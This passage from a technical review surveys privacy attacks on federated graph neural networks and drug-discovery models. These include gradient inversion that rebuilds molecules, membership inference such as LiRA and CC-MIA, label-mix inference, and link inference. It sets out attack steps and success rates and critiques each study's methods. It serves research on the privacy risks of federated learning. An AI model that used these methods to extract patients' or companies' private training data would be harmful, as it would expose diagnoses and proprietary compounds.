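| Fewer nodes than layer outputs | Usually | Brain maps with 268 regions just fit in a layer with 300 outputs, large patient networks do not |

GRAIN requires that the attacker can list the possible values in the data. It therefore doesn't apply to brain maps, whose connection strengths can take any value, or to patient networks that use exact blood test results. If a hospital sorts those results into a few ranges before training, the attacker can list the ranges and the requirement is met.

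The choice of model affected exact recovery far more on social and citation networks than on Tox21. Drencheva and colleagues exactly recovered 79% of subgraphs with up to 40 users from the Pokec social network when the model was a GAT, but only 15% when it was a GCN. On subgraphs of CiteSeer, a citation network, the figures were 61% and 20%. Neither dataset contains hospital data.

Removing the number of neighbours from the features lowered exact recovery on CiteSeer with a GAT from 61% to 32%. Drencheva and colleagues did not repeat this test on molecules, where the change might reduce recovery less because other features can reveal the number of neighbours. For example, an attacker who finds a neutral carbon with two hydrogens and only single bonds can infer that it has two neighbours.

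Narrower layers protect only the larger molecules, which GRAIN rarely recovers even without this change. Reducing the width from 300 to 64 made almost no difference. At a width of 32, GRAIN recovered none of the molecules with 26 atoms or more, but still recovered 79% of those with up to 15. To get this limited protection, a company would have to make its model much smaller and probably less accurate.

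### One molecule per gradient

Drencheva and colleagues do not state a batch size, but their algorithm shows that each gradient came from one graph. In the algorithm's last step, the attacker computes the gradient of one finished graph with one label and checks whether it exactly matches the client's gradient. If the client had averaged gradients over two different molecules, the gradient computed from the correct structure of either one would not match.

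GRAIN could in principle search for both molecules together, but if 1,000 finished molecules were plausible, the attacker would have to compare about 500,000 pairs. For a batch of three, there would be more than 160 million combinations. The published recovery rates therefore apply to an institution that reports after each molecule, which few would have a reason to do.

### Recovering large batches one record at a time

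Attacks on images and tables have avoided this problem. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that separates a batch by removing one record at a time. It works on models whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every output, or neuron, receives the whole record. When a record gives a neuron a negative value, the neuron outputs zero and the record adds nothing to that neuron's gradient.

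Suppose a batch contains records A, B and C. One neuron is active only for A, another for A and B, and a third for all three. Dividing the first neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives A exactly. The attacker then computes A's contribution to the whole gradient and subtracts it. The second neuron's gradient now comes only from B, so the same division gives B, and subtracting B's contribution leaves only C's in the third neuron's gradient.

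A wrong subtraction would corrupt every later step, so the attacker checks each candidate record first. The attacker runs it through the model with every possible label and compares the bias gradient it would produce with the observed one. The gradient fits if the candidate is a genuine record with its true label, but no label makes a mixture of records fit. This check needs no original data and can confirm each record separately, before the rest of the batch is known.

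The table gives the average share of records that an honest-but-curious server recovered:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| HARUS (table of smartphone movement data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The 94% to 100% recovery that the paper emphasises for batches of up to 128 therefore holds for ImageNet but not for every kind of data. A malicious server did better, recovering every HARUS record in batches of up to 512 after using one batch of similar data to adjust the first layer's biases.

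The attack recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that stay inactive for other records. In one batch of 256 images, it removed 61 in five rounds and then stalled, and most of the 61 were atypical. If medical records behave the same way, a patient with a rare disease would be at greater risk than average.

Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *No More Guessing* that such a check matters most for tables, because a wrong row of numbers can look as plausible as a real one. Anyone can see that a badly reconstructed photograph is wrong. Recovering a tenth of the records correctly is a serious breach if the attacker can tell which ones they are, but much less useful to the attacker otherwise. Molecules fall between photographs and tables, since a chemist would reject a carbon with six bonds, but many wrong structures are reasonable compounds.

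The attack by Diana and colleagues requires a malicious server. The server gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron becomes active at a different threshold. The difference between the gradients of two neighbouring neurons then comes only from the records between their thresholds. An algebraic test shows whether there is exactly one such record. If there are more, the server sets closer thresholds in the next round. Diana and colleagues recovered both the features and the target values exactly from large batches of tabular data, including targets that can take any value, as a drug company's measurements would. For the attack to work, the client has to compute each gradient on all its data and accept the altered weights without checking them.

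Attackers may not need to know the exact batch size either. In image experiments, Bouros and Liavas found that moderately overestimating it usually did little harm to the reconstructions and sometimes improved them. But they scored only the best reconstructions, which assumes that the attacker can recognise and discard the bad ones.

### Why other studies find inversion weak

In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a much more reassuring conclusion about images. They find that gradient matching is the most practical type of attack, because it needs neither a malicious server nor extra data, but that it reconstructs images poorly. Larger batches and more complex networks made the reconstructions worse. A single image sent through ResNet-50, a deep image network, was harder to recover than a batch of 64 sent through the smaller ResNet-18.

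Training the model also made reconstruction harder. In a well-trained model, different images produce similar gradients, so matching the gradient reveals less about which image produced it. Matching also reveals less when several images in a batch have the same label. Many molecular models predict a yes-or-no property, so large batches will contain many molecules with the same label, and gradient matching probably works less well on them too.

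Guo and colleagues add that FedAvg by itself makes gradient matching harder, though it does not make recovery impossible. Researchers have reconstructed images from updates that covered several passes through the data, and *NL-SME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to improve attacks on multi-step updates.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker nearly ideal conditions, with one image, one local step and a known label. Of five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture. Adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture almost entirely to noise.

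An attack might fail only because the search was poor, so they also started the search from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. With three of the five models, in versions adapted to small images, the result was only about as good as the starting point. This suggests that the gradient contributed little. However, the attack used no learned knowledge of what images look like, and such knowledge can make attacks considerably stronger.

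Valadi and colleagues have a practical reason to want realistic estimates of the risk. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that model weights might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in the estimates too. They caution that they tested one image per setting and that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

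The two groups of studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different attacks on different networks. Valadi and colleagues tried to match the gradients of deep networks that mix information from the whole image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi solved equations for a two-layer network whose first layer receives the record directly. They also used random starting weights, so their results apply most clearly to the first round of training. A federation would send an update from a network with random weights only if it trained from scratch instead of starting from a model trained on public data.

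### What researchers have tested on graphs

Molecular models are usually closer to the second kind of network. They often have only a few layers, and the first one receives each atom's features directly. GRAIN still recovered 49% of the molecules with a pre-trained GCN, down from 68%, so training protects less here than the image studies might suggest. The drop may occur because a trained model makes smaller errors, which makes the gradient harder to distinguish from rounding error.

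The other conditions have had much less testing on graphs:

| Condition | Images and tables | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Many records in one gradient | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover most of a batch of 128 ImageNet images; Valadi and colleagues fail with two | Sinha and colleagues recover node features from batches of 50; GRAIN handles one graph |
| Trained model | Guo and colleagues find worse reconstructions | GRAIN recovers 49% instead of 68% |
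| Several local steps | Guo and colleagues find that FedAvg resists gradient matching | Drencheva and colleagues leave FedAvg to future work |
| Attacker can confirm the result | Yes, for single records within a batch | Yes, for one graph on its own |

Wei and colleagues also tried batches of up to 16 molecules. Their scores did not change, but this may be due to the auxiliary graphs. Xiao and colleagues' attack adapts gradient matching to molecules, so it probably has the weaknesses that Guo and colleagues describe.

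Removing records one at a time might also work on graphs. Subtracting the correct molecule's gradient from that of a small batch removes its atoms' contribution and should lower the rank, while subtracting a wrong molecule's gradient would usually raise it. An attacker could use this to confirm one molecule before finding the others, which GRAIN cannot do. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi might also separate the molecules' pooled vectors at the fully connected layer that follows pooling in many models. This would be enough to check whether a suspected compound was in the batch. Models that take chemical fingerprints as input are more directly exposed because they usually start with a fully connected layer.

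Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over the whole batch, could hinder GRAIN. Each atom's values would depend on every other atom in the batch, so the attacker could no longer compute them from the atom's neighbourhood alone. But clients often share running averages of these statistics with the server. Valadi and colleagues show that, after a single local step, the server can use them to calculate the batch's exact average and spread, which would remove the obstacle.

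How far GRAIN's method could be extended probably depends most on the number of atoms used to compute each update, because the span test stops rejecting false neighbourhoods once the atoms far outnumber a layer's outputs. An update from 8,000 molecules would leave the attacker with no usable pieces to assemble. If a company sent a separate gradient for every ten molecules of 25 atoms each (250 atoms in total), the test could still reject most false neighbourhoods in layers with 300 outputs. The attacker would then lack only a practical way to sort the remaining neighbourhoods into ten molecules.

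## Experiments that infer membership, links and statistics during training

An update averaged over thousands of records can leak private information even when no single record can be reconstructed from it. An attacker may only want to know whether a particular patient was in the training data, whether two patients are connected, or what share of a company's compounds were active. Researchers have tried all three kinds of inference on federated graph models, with either the server or an ordinary member as the attacker.

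All of these experiments used public networks rather than data on patients or molecules. The networks link research papers that cite each other, scientists who write together, products that people buy together, films, or users of the streaming site Twitch. Even PubMed, a popular dataset with a medical-sounding name, is a network of citations between papers about diabetes. The researchers usually split one network into pieces and treated each piece as a client.

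### Whether a hospital trained on a patient's record

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns This Sample*, study an attacker who is one member of the federation. The attacker already has a node's features, as a hospital would for someone it once treated, and wants to know whether another member trained on that node. The attacker sees the shared model after every round and also needs a public network of the same general kind as a stand-in. Their attack, CC-MIA, has four steps:

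1. The attacker trains a separate GNN on the stand-in network, where the attacker knows which nodes were used for training.
2. The attacker collects the 128 numbers that this GNN's first layer produces for each node.
3. A classifier learns to tell training nodes from other nodes by these numbers.
4. The attacker runs the target node through the shared model and gives the resulting numbers to the classifier.

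The attack relies on the tendency of models to fit their training records more closely than other records. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Across six networks and five ways of combining the clients' updates, CC-MIA scored:

| Shared model | AUC for membership |
|---|---|
| GCN | 0.65–0.87 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.58–0.80 |
| GAT | 0.59–0.65 |

Two older attacks designed for models trained in one place scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the GCN. The GAT leaked least here, although it was the easier target when Drencheva and colleagues reconstructed whole graphs.

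These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several stand-in networks and reported the one that worked best for each target. A real attacker could not identify that network without knowing the answers. Without a stand-in, the AUC fell below 0.60 on three of the networks. It is also unclear why the classifier transfers at all, because the 128 outputs do not normally represent the same things in two separately trained networks.

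The harm to a patient from membership inference depends on what the patients in the network have in common. If several hospitals train a model only on people with Huntington's disease, correctly inferring that someone is in the training data discloses their diagnosis, perhaps to a hospital that treated them for a broken leg. If the network includes all of a hospital's patients, the same inference would reveal little more than that the person had been a patient there.

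How far the attacker can trust a flag depends on what share of the people tested are members. An AUC of 0.86 is compatible with flagging 78% of members and wrongly flagging 22% of non-members. In the experiment, 40% of the nodes were members, so about 70% of the flags would be right. If a hospital instead tested 10,000 former patients, of whom 100 were in the Huntington's data, it would get 78 correct flags and about 2,200 false ones. The attack is therefore poorly suited to searching a large list with few members. It is more worrying for a person the attacker already suspects is a member, since a flag would raise a 50% probability of membership to 78%.

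A patient whom the attack labels a non-member could still be in the hospital's graph. The non-members in the experiment came from the same networks as the members, but the clients had not trained on their labels.

### Which hospital holds the record

In the second half of CC-MIA, the attacker identifies the client that holds the node. To do this, the attacker also intercepts the gradients that the other clients send, so the results are better evidence of what a server could do than of what another hospital could do.

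The attacker first estimates each client's graph by gradient matching, with the same smoothness and sparsity terms that Sinha and colleagues use. The attacker then averages the estimated nodes by label, which gives one typical vector per client for each label, and assigns the target to the client whose typical vector for the target's label is closest. With FedAvg and a GCN, the share of correct assignments was:

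| Network | 3 clients | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS (co-authors) | 42% | 35% | 22% |
| Physics (co-authors) | 43% | 34% | 20% |
| DBLP (citations) | 53% | 37% | 23% |
| Guessing evenly | 33% | 20% | 10% |

Guessing evenly among clients is too weak a baseline for this attack. The attacker must already know the target's label, so a fair test would compare the attack with guessing from the label alone. The label helps because Li and colleagues split each network with a method that keeps closely linked nodes together, which leaves some clients with far more nodes of one label than others. If one of ten hospitals treats 30% of the federation's epilepsy patients, an attacker who knows that a patient has epilepsy can guess that hospital and be right 30% of the time without looking at a gradient.

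The reported accuracy of the reconstructed features is also hard to believe. The errors range from 0.0002 to 0.0044, on a scale where guessing all zeros scores 1. With features that accurate, the attacker could look the patient up among the reconstructed nodes and would almost always name the right hospital, but the table suggests a much rougher reconstruction.

Even so, an attack that is only modestly better than guessing could matter if the member institutions specialise. Learning that a person's record is probably at a cancer centre rather than a general hospital is close to learning the diagnosis.

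### Reading the mix of labels from the last layer

Averaging does not hide a statistic that is itself an average. With cross-entropy loss, a record's error for a class is the predicted probability, less 1 if the class is correct, so averaging over a client's records gives each class a bias gradient of

average predicted probability − share of records in that class

Suppose a drug company trains on 8,000 molecules, of which 160 are active against a target, a hit rate of 2%. If the untrained model gives every molecule a 50% chance of being active, the bias gradient for "active" is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. A server that knows the starting prediction can subtract the gradient from it to get the 2% hit rate. The server also receives the number of records for averaging, so it can calculate that 160 molecules were active.

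In practice the server has to estimate the average prediction, for example by running public molecules through the model. An error of two percentage points would be as large as the hit rate. As training goes on, the average prediction approaches the true share and the bias gradient shrinks towards zero, so a single late gradient is less informative. The formula is also not exact for the net change over several local steps.

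*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) infers each client's mix of labels from the changes to the last layer of its model. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that watches ten clients for 50 rounds and keeps only these changes. The server also has data of the same kind with the same labels, which in the experiments was 20% of the original dataset. It divides this data among simulated clients with different mixes of labels, runs federations with them, and records how each client's last layer changes. It then trains a small neural network to predict the mix from the changes and applies the network to the real clients.

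The main score adds up the differences between the true and estimated shares of records in each class. It runs from 0 to 2, and a score of 0.2 means the estimate puts 10% of the records in the wrong class. For clients with random mixes of labels, the attack on a GCN scored between 0.09 and 0.23 on four citation and shopping networks, compared with 0.34 to 1.05 for random guesses. When the server had only artificially generated graphs to learn from, the attack scored between 0.29 and 0.71.

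Clients with an equal share of every label are a less useful test. The attack scored between 0.15 and 0.44, but a server that always answered "equal shares" would score a perfect 0. The same simple answer is a helpful yardstick at the other extreme, where all of a client's records have one label:

| Network | Fed-Listing | Random guess | Always answering "equal shares" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (7 labels) | 1.29 | 1.79 | 1.71 |
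| PubMed (3 labels) | 1.20 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Citeseer (6 labels) | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| Amazon Computers (10 labels) | 0.86 | 1.73 | 1.80 |

The attack clearly beat the fixed answer on Cora and Amazon Computers, but did no better than it on Citeseer. This is odd, because one-label clients should be the easiest case, since by the formula above only the client's own label has a negative bias gradient. The weak scores therefore probably reflect how the attacker's network learned, and they are no reassurance for a company whose compounds are nearly all inactive.

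*EC-LDA* (2025) shows that a malicious server can do much better by shrinking the model's weights before sending it out. This makes the predictions for different nodes nearly alike, which in effect gives the server the average prediction that the formula requires. The estimated and true mixes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 on every network tested, where 1 means they are proportional. The perfect scores for predicting links mean little, because the experiment used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so always answering half and half would also score perfectly. Nakarmi and colleagues point out that changing the weights makes the attack easier to detect and reduces the shared model's accuracy.

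### What a label mix reveals about a company or a hospital

A high similarity score can hide a large error in an estimated hit rate. If 2% of a company's compounds are active and the attacker estimates 10%, the cosine similarity is 0.996, even though the estimate is five times too high. The best score that Nakarmi and colleagues report for their own attack, 0.09, would amount to an error of nearly five percentage points with two labels. With an error that large, an attacker could not distinguish a hit rate of 2% from one of 6%, a difference that might matter a great deal to a rival. An exact first-round gradient or a malicious server poses a greater risk of exposing the hit rate.

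Rough estimates expose hospitals more, because their mix of cases is usually more balanced. An estimate that 60% of a clinic's scans show a tumour, accurate to within ten percentage points, reveals something about its patients and its business. Published statistics may already include some of this information, but they may not cover a small or newly opened unit.

Bai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *LPIA*, infer only a client's most and least common labels, rather than the full mix, by measuring how sensitive the model is to each label in the client's updates. They tested this on three kinds of GNN and four graph datasets. In a yes-or-no screening test, the most common label is almost always "inactive", so learning it would not help a competitor. The attack would reveal more if the labels were diseases or types of drug target, because the most common one could be the institution's speciality.

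Statistics about the graph may also leak. In *PIAFGNN* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one of 15 clients infers a property of another client's graphs, either the number of nodes or the number of edges. Its accuracy was above 70% in most tests and 82.8% at best, compared with 50% for random guessing. The server sends every client gradients for the node vectors as well as the usual model gradients. The attacker subtracts its own contribution and compares changes from round to round to separate the target from the other 13 clients. Molecular federations would not normally send node vectors. Liu and colleagues note that such properties can be proprietary for molecules, but they did not test models that make predictions about whole graphs.

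### Disturbing the training to find a link

A GNN's prediction for one patient depends partly on that patient's neighbours. *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious member can use this dependence to infer links. The member picks a node in its own data and, for a limited period, trains the shared model to be wrong about it. It then compares the model's predictions for other nodes before and after. Predictions should shift more for nodes linked to the chosen one than for nodes further away.

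In one version the attacker only gives the chosen node a false label. In the stronger version, GALIA, the attacker manipulates the update itself. The tests had five clients, one of them malicious, and the attack began once the model had nearly finished learning. Precision is the share of reported neighbours that are real, and recall is the share of real neighbours that the attack finds, counting neighbours up to three links away. With a GCN and FedAvg, GALIA compared as follows with LinkTeller, an earlier attack that changes node features and watches the effect:

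| Network | GALIA precision | GALIA recall | LinkTeller precision | LinkTeller recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 95% | 99% | 77% | 85% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 91% | 95% | 73% | 79% |
| PubMed (citations) | 93% | 97% | 79% | 87% |
| DBLP (papers and authors) | 90% | 93% | 74% | 81% |
| IMDB (films) | 88% | 91% | 72% | 79% |

These figures include no comparison with guessing, but Yang and colleagues also report that GALIA separated directly linked nodes from unlinked ones on Cora with an AUC of 0.98. Its AUC was much lower, at 0.72, for separating direct neighbours from nodes two links away. That is hard to reconcile with a precision of 95%, because a reported neighbour was supposed to count only if the attacker also got the distance right.

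The paper illustrates the attack with hospitals. A link might mean that two patients are related, or that the same person appears in two hospitals' records. To find such a link, the malicious hospital would need predictions for another hospital's patients, which normally require those patients' features. The federation would also have to pass information along the links between hospitals. If the hospitals share only model weights, a disturbance can reach other patients only through those weights, and would tend to affect patients with similar records whether or not they are linked.

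Linked papers often have similar features, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of the links from the effect of feature similarity. A useful control would compare linked pairs of nodes with unlinked pairs whose features are just as similar. The attack was more successful when the clients' data overlapped more, which suggests that the links themselves contribute.

The shared model's training accuracy also fell during the GALIA attack, from about 95% to 71%, and afterwards recovered only to about 84%. Other hospitals would surely notice the drop, though they might not know which member caused it or recognise it as an attack on privacy.

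### When two institutions hold different data on the same people

In vertical federated learning, an attacker can look for links without interfering with training. Zari, Xu and colleagues, in *Link Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Graph Learning*, study a setting with three parties. In a medical version, a hospital would hold a patient network and some features, an insurer would hold other features of the same patients, and a server would hold the diagnoses. The insurer is an honest-but-curious attacker. To train its part of the model, it receives a separate gradient for every patient in the batch at each training step.

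The attack compares these gradients two at a time. If they point in nearly the same direction, the insurer guesses that the hospital's network links the two patients. In a simple model with one yes-or-no output, patient i's gradient is

gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) a

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of disease, yᵢ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and a is a list of weights that is the same for everyone. If the model gives two patients a 30% chance of disease and only the first is sick, their gradients are −0.7a and 0.3a, which point in opposite directions. Two sick patients' gradients always point the same way, as do two healthy patients'.

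The insurer therefore detects shared diagnoses and treats them as a sign of a link. In a test on 10,000 linked and 10,000 unlinked pairs of Amazon products, the gradient attack correctly identified 8,110 links, and an attack that used only the labels also found 8,108 of those. For patients, exposing the diagnoses may be worse than exposing the links. The gradient directions sort everyone into two groups, and if the disease is rare, the smaller group presumably has it. *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs* (2023) infers the labels directly, with 100% accuracy in most tests and without any labelled examples.

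The links themselves are less secure a conclusion. Zari and colleagues report accuracies of 78% to 83% on citation and shopping networks and 51% to 59% on three Twitch networks. They also derive the accuracy of guessing a link whenever two labels match:

accuracy = (2h − 1)d + N/(N − 1) × (1 − Σα²)

Here h is the share of links that join nodes with the same label, d is the share of all pairs that are linked, N is the number of nodes, and each α is the share of nodes with one label. Since d is well below 1% in these networks, the first term is close to zero, and the rest is approximately the chance that two random nodes have different labels. That chance is 0.82 on Cora, where the label attack's accuracy was 81.7%. An attacker who predicted no links would be correct on about 99.9% of Cora's pairs.

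In the test on Amazon products, the attack found 81% of the links and wrongly flagged 16% of the unlinked pairs, which is much better than guessing. But only 0.41% of the pairs in the full network of 7,650 products are linked, so at the same error rates, about one in 50 flagged pairs would be a real link.

A hospital that predicts one yes-or-no diagnosis would be closer to the Twitch case, which also has two labels. If 10% of patients have the disease, 82% of all patient pairs share a label, so a shared label is very weak evidence of a link. With dozens of diagnoses, a shared label would be stronger evidence if linked patients tend to have the same diagnosis.

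### Which results carry over to hospitals and drug companies

The leak of label statistics applies most directly to molecular and medical graphs. The formula for the last layer's bias does not involve edges, so the leak affects molecules and brain maps as well as patient networks. Training on more records does not weaken it. The learned attack's accuracy on real screening data or diagnoses is still unknown.

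Link inference does not apply to federations that train on whole molecules, such as the drug discovery setting that Wei and colleagues describe. No bond joins one company's molecule to another's, so an attack like GALIA has no link between clients to find. The same is true of brain connection maps. The risk to a company would be greater if the partners trained on a shared network of compounds and proteins, where a link could mean that a secret compound acts on a particular protein.

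In patient networks, how much an attacker gains by discovering a link depends on what the links represent. If they represent similarity, an attacker who already has both patients' features can usually calculate whether the patients are similar, and gains little from an attack. Discovering a family relationship or contact during an outbreak can reveal more, because the attacker may not be able to infer it from the two patients' records. Hospitals also have the most reason to connect patients across institutions in family and contact networks.

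Membership inference results are the hardest to apply from citation networks to medical or molecular data. The attack usually works better when a model has few training records and fits them closely, so membership in a network of people with a rare disease could be easier to infer than the experiments suggest. But a patient described by 20 routine test results may be harder to tell apart from others than a paper in Cora, which has 1,433 features. CC-MIA infers membership for single nodes, and the closest evidence for whole molecules comes from membership tests on finished models, where the attacker sees no updates.

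## Experiments on what a finished molecular model gives away

Secure aggregation can hide every company's updates from the server and the other partners. Each partner still receives the finished model, its reason for joining, and can run any molecule through it. Pejo and colleagues point out that the partners might also sell the model to outsiders. A buyer would have only the final version, whereas the attacker in CC-MIA followed the shared model from round to round.

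Hiding the updates reduces what leaks. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) reports a test on patients' immune-cell data in which a coordinator who saw each site's contribution could tell members from non-members with an AUC of 0.906. The AUC fell to 0.609 when only the merged result was visible. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for gene-activity data, an attack on the released model also did much better than guessing. Neither study used graphs, but both suggest that the finished model should be tested separately.

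### Testing whether a molecule was in the training data

The simplest membership test is to run the candidate molecule through the model and measure the model's confidence in the correct label. High confidence suggests that the molecule was in the training data, but some molecules are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the images the model fitted best, which should have been the easiest to identify as members.

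Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for how hard each record is:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains many comparison models, including the candidate in the training data of about half of them.
2. The attacker records the probability p that each comparison model gives the candidate's correct label, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which follows a bell curve more closely.
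3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the candidate and another to the scores of those that did not.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score for the candidate and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5:

| | Hard molecule | Easy molecule |
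|---|---|---|
| Average score of models that trained on it | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average score of models that did not | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Target model's score | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Target model's probability for the correct label | 95% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 1.02 |

The target model is more confident about the easy molecule, but only the hard one gives evidence of membership.

A later attack, RMIA, needs fewer comparison models, and Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) report in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* that it can work with just one. The attacker divides the target model's probability for the candidate molecule by the comparison models' average, then does the same for many other molecules. The attacker then counts how often the candidate's ratio is higher than another molecule's by a set factor, such as two.

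Both attacks need only the model's outputs. A federation partner also has the weights, but these may not help much. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that attacks using the weights are sometimes slightly better, and that a record's final loss is the best single sign of membership.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

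Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker finds while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) treats this as the standard measure of a model's privacy risk. The measure suits drug discovery because a competitor will run the attack on many more candidates than there are members among them, and may have to make and test each compound it flags.

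### Tests on four drug discovery datasets

Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, ran both attacks on models that predict a yes-or-no property of a molecule. The team included researchers from AstraZeneca, and also Tetko, who had proposed sharing surrogate data twenty years earlier. They used four public datasets:

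| Property | Training molecules | Share with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the blood into the brain | 859 | 76% |
| Causes mutations in the Ames test | 3,264 | 54% |
| Enriched for binding to the enzyme carbonic anhydrase IX | 48,837 | 4.9% |
| Blocks hERG, a potassium channel in the heart | 137,853 | 4.5% |

The researchers compared six ways of representing a molecule. Four were lists of structural features, fed into fully connected networks: two sizes of extended-connectivity fingerprint, another hashed fingerprint, and the MACCS keys, which record the presence or absence of 166 patterns. The fifth was SMILES, a text notation, fed into a pre-trained language network followed by a convolutional one. The last was the molecular graph, fed into Chemprop, a widely used GNN. The researchers trained every combination 20 times, with standard measures against overfitting and ten comparison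 models for each target. All training was centralized, so the results concern finished models in general rather than federated ones in particular.

The median true positive rate on the blood-brain data was between 1% and 3% for most representations (9 to 26 of the 859 training molecules) when the threshold was set so high that the attacker flagged no non-members. Chance would have identified two. The rates were lower on larger datasets. On each of the two largest, only one of the two attacks beat chance, and it was a different attack for each dataset.

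LiRA identified 23 training molecules from a typical fingerprint model of the blood-brain data. Using both attacks raised this to 53, because they often found different molecules. When the researchers allowed ten false positives, LiRA alone found 100.

A real attacker would do somewhat worse, because setting a threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member requires knowing which molecules are non-members. Even then, about one in 860 new non-members would be expected to score above the threshold, because it was based on at most 859 non-members.

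Jebreel and Sánchez measured how much this matters, using images and shopping records. They set the thresholds from the comparison models alone and assumed that 1% of the tested records were members. For models well protected against overfitting, the share of flagged records that were members often fell to between 60% and 70%. The set of records the attack flagged also changed considerably when they repeated the training. However, Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 comparison models, while Krüger and colleagues trained only ten in the molecular study. A competitor who trained more than ten might therefore find more molecules than Krüger and colleagues did.

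### Rare labels and unusual structures

In the blood-brain example, 21 of the 23 molecules LiRA identified cannot cross into the brain, although such molecules make up only 24% of the data. LiRA found about 10% of this minority class and well under 1% of the majority. The minority class was also overrepresented in the hERG results. For four of the six representations, blockers made up between 66% and 80% of the molecules LiRA identified but only 4.5% of the dataset.

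This is bad for drug companies because the minority in a screening test is usually the few compounds that work. The hERG blockers are different because blocking that channel can endanger the heart, but a competitor would also benefit from knowing which of a company's compounds block it.

Krüger and colleagues suggest that minority molecules are easier to identify because they are less varied in the training data. The training method may also contribute. To stop the models from ignoring the rare class, they weighted each error inversely to the frequency of its label, so one hERG blocker counted as much as about 21 non-blockers. Weighting a molecule this heavily may make the model more likely to memorise it. Repeating the experiment without the weights would show how much of the effect is due to them.

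Structurally unusual molecules were also easier to identify. On the two smaller datasets, the identified molecules were significantly less similar to their nearest neighbour in the training data in more than 80% of the comparisons. A company's newest chemical series could therefore be its most exposed. But Krüger and colleagues note that the attacker needs similar molecules to train the comparison models, and a competitor may not have any if the chemistry is very new.

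### Why graph models may leak less

The graph models leaked least on all four datasets. The median true positive rate of attacks on them was on average 66% lower than for the other representations, and on the two largest datasets neither attack beat chance. The graph models were also among the most accurate at predicting the properties.

Weight sharing may be one reason. A network that reads fingerprints has separate weights for every slot, so if only three training molecules contain a certain fragment, the weights for its slot can adapt to those three. A GNN applies the same weights to every atom, which leaves less room to fit a single molecule. This does not explain all the results, because the convolutional network also reuses its weights along the SMILES text and the MACCS keys have only 166 slots, yet both leaked more than the graphs.

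The graph models may also have overfitted less. Krüger and colleagues found no clear link between leakage and performance on new molecules, but that comparison can miss overfitting that shows up only in the model's confidence. One image classifier that Jebreel and Sánchez tested was 99.9% accurate on its training images and 93.6% accurate on new ones, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new ones. Comparing training and test losses across the six representations would be a simple way to check whether the graph models overfitted less.

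Alternatively, the attacks may work less well on graph networks. Krüger and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because two different attacks agree and neither depends on the network's design. But both attacks used the same ten comparison models, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Those models trained for a fixed 15 epochs (passes through the data), while the target models trained until they stopped improving. If this mismatch was worse for Chemprop than for the other networks, it would have weakened both attacks.

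The evidence therefore supports lower leakage for these two attacks and this one GNN, but it does not show that graph models are safe. The attack in Dai and Lu's *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) needs only the predicted label. It slightly alters a graph's features many times and checks how often the label stays the same, because predictions tend to be more stable for training graphs. Its average accuracy reached 82.5%, a measure with the weakness that Carlini and colleagues describe. The lower leakage also does not extend to training, where GRAIN rebuilt whole molecules from a GNN's gradients.

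### The 2022 risk assessment

Pejo and colleagues had already tested membership attacks on a federated molecular model, with support from the MELLODDY project. They split ChEMBL, a public collection of compounds, among ten simulated companies. The companies jointly trained the first part of the model, the trunk, which converts a fingerprint into 40 numbers. Each company kept its own second part, the head, which turns those numbers into predictions, so a partner could not get predictions for another company's tests and had to base its attack on the trunk's output.

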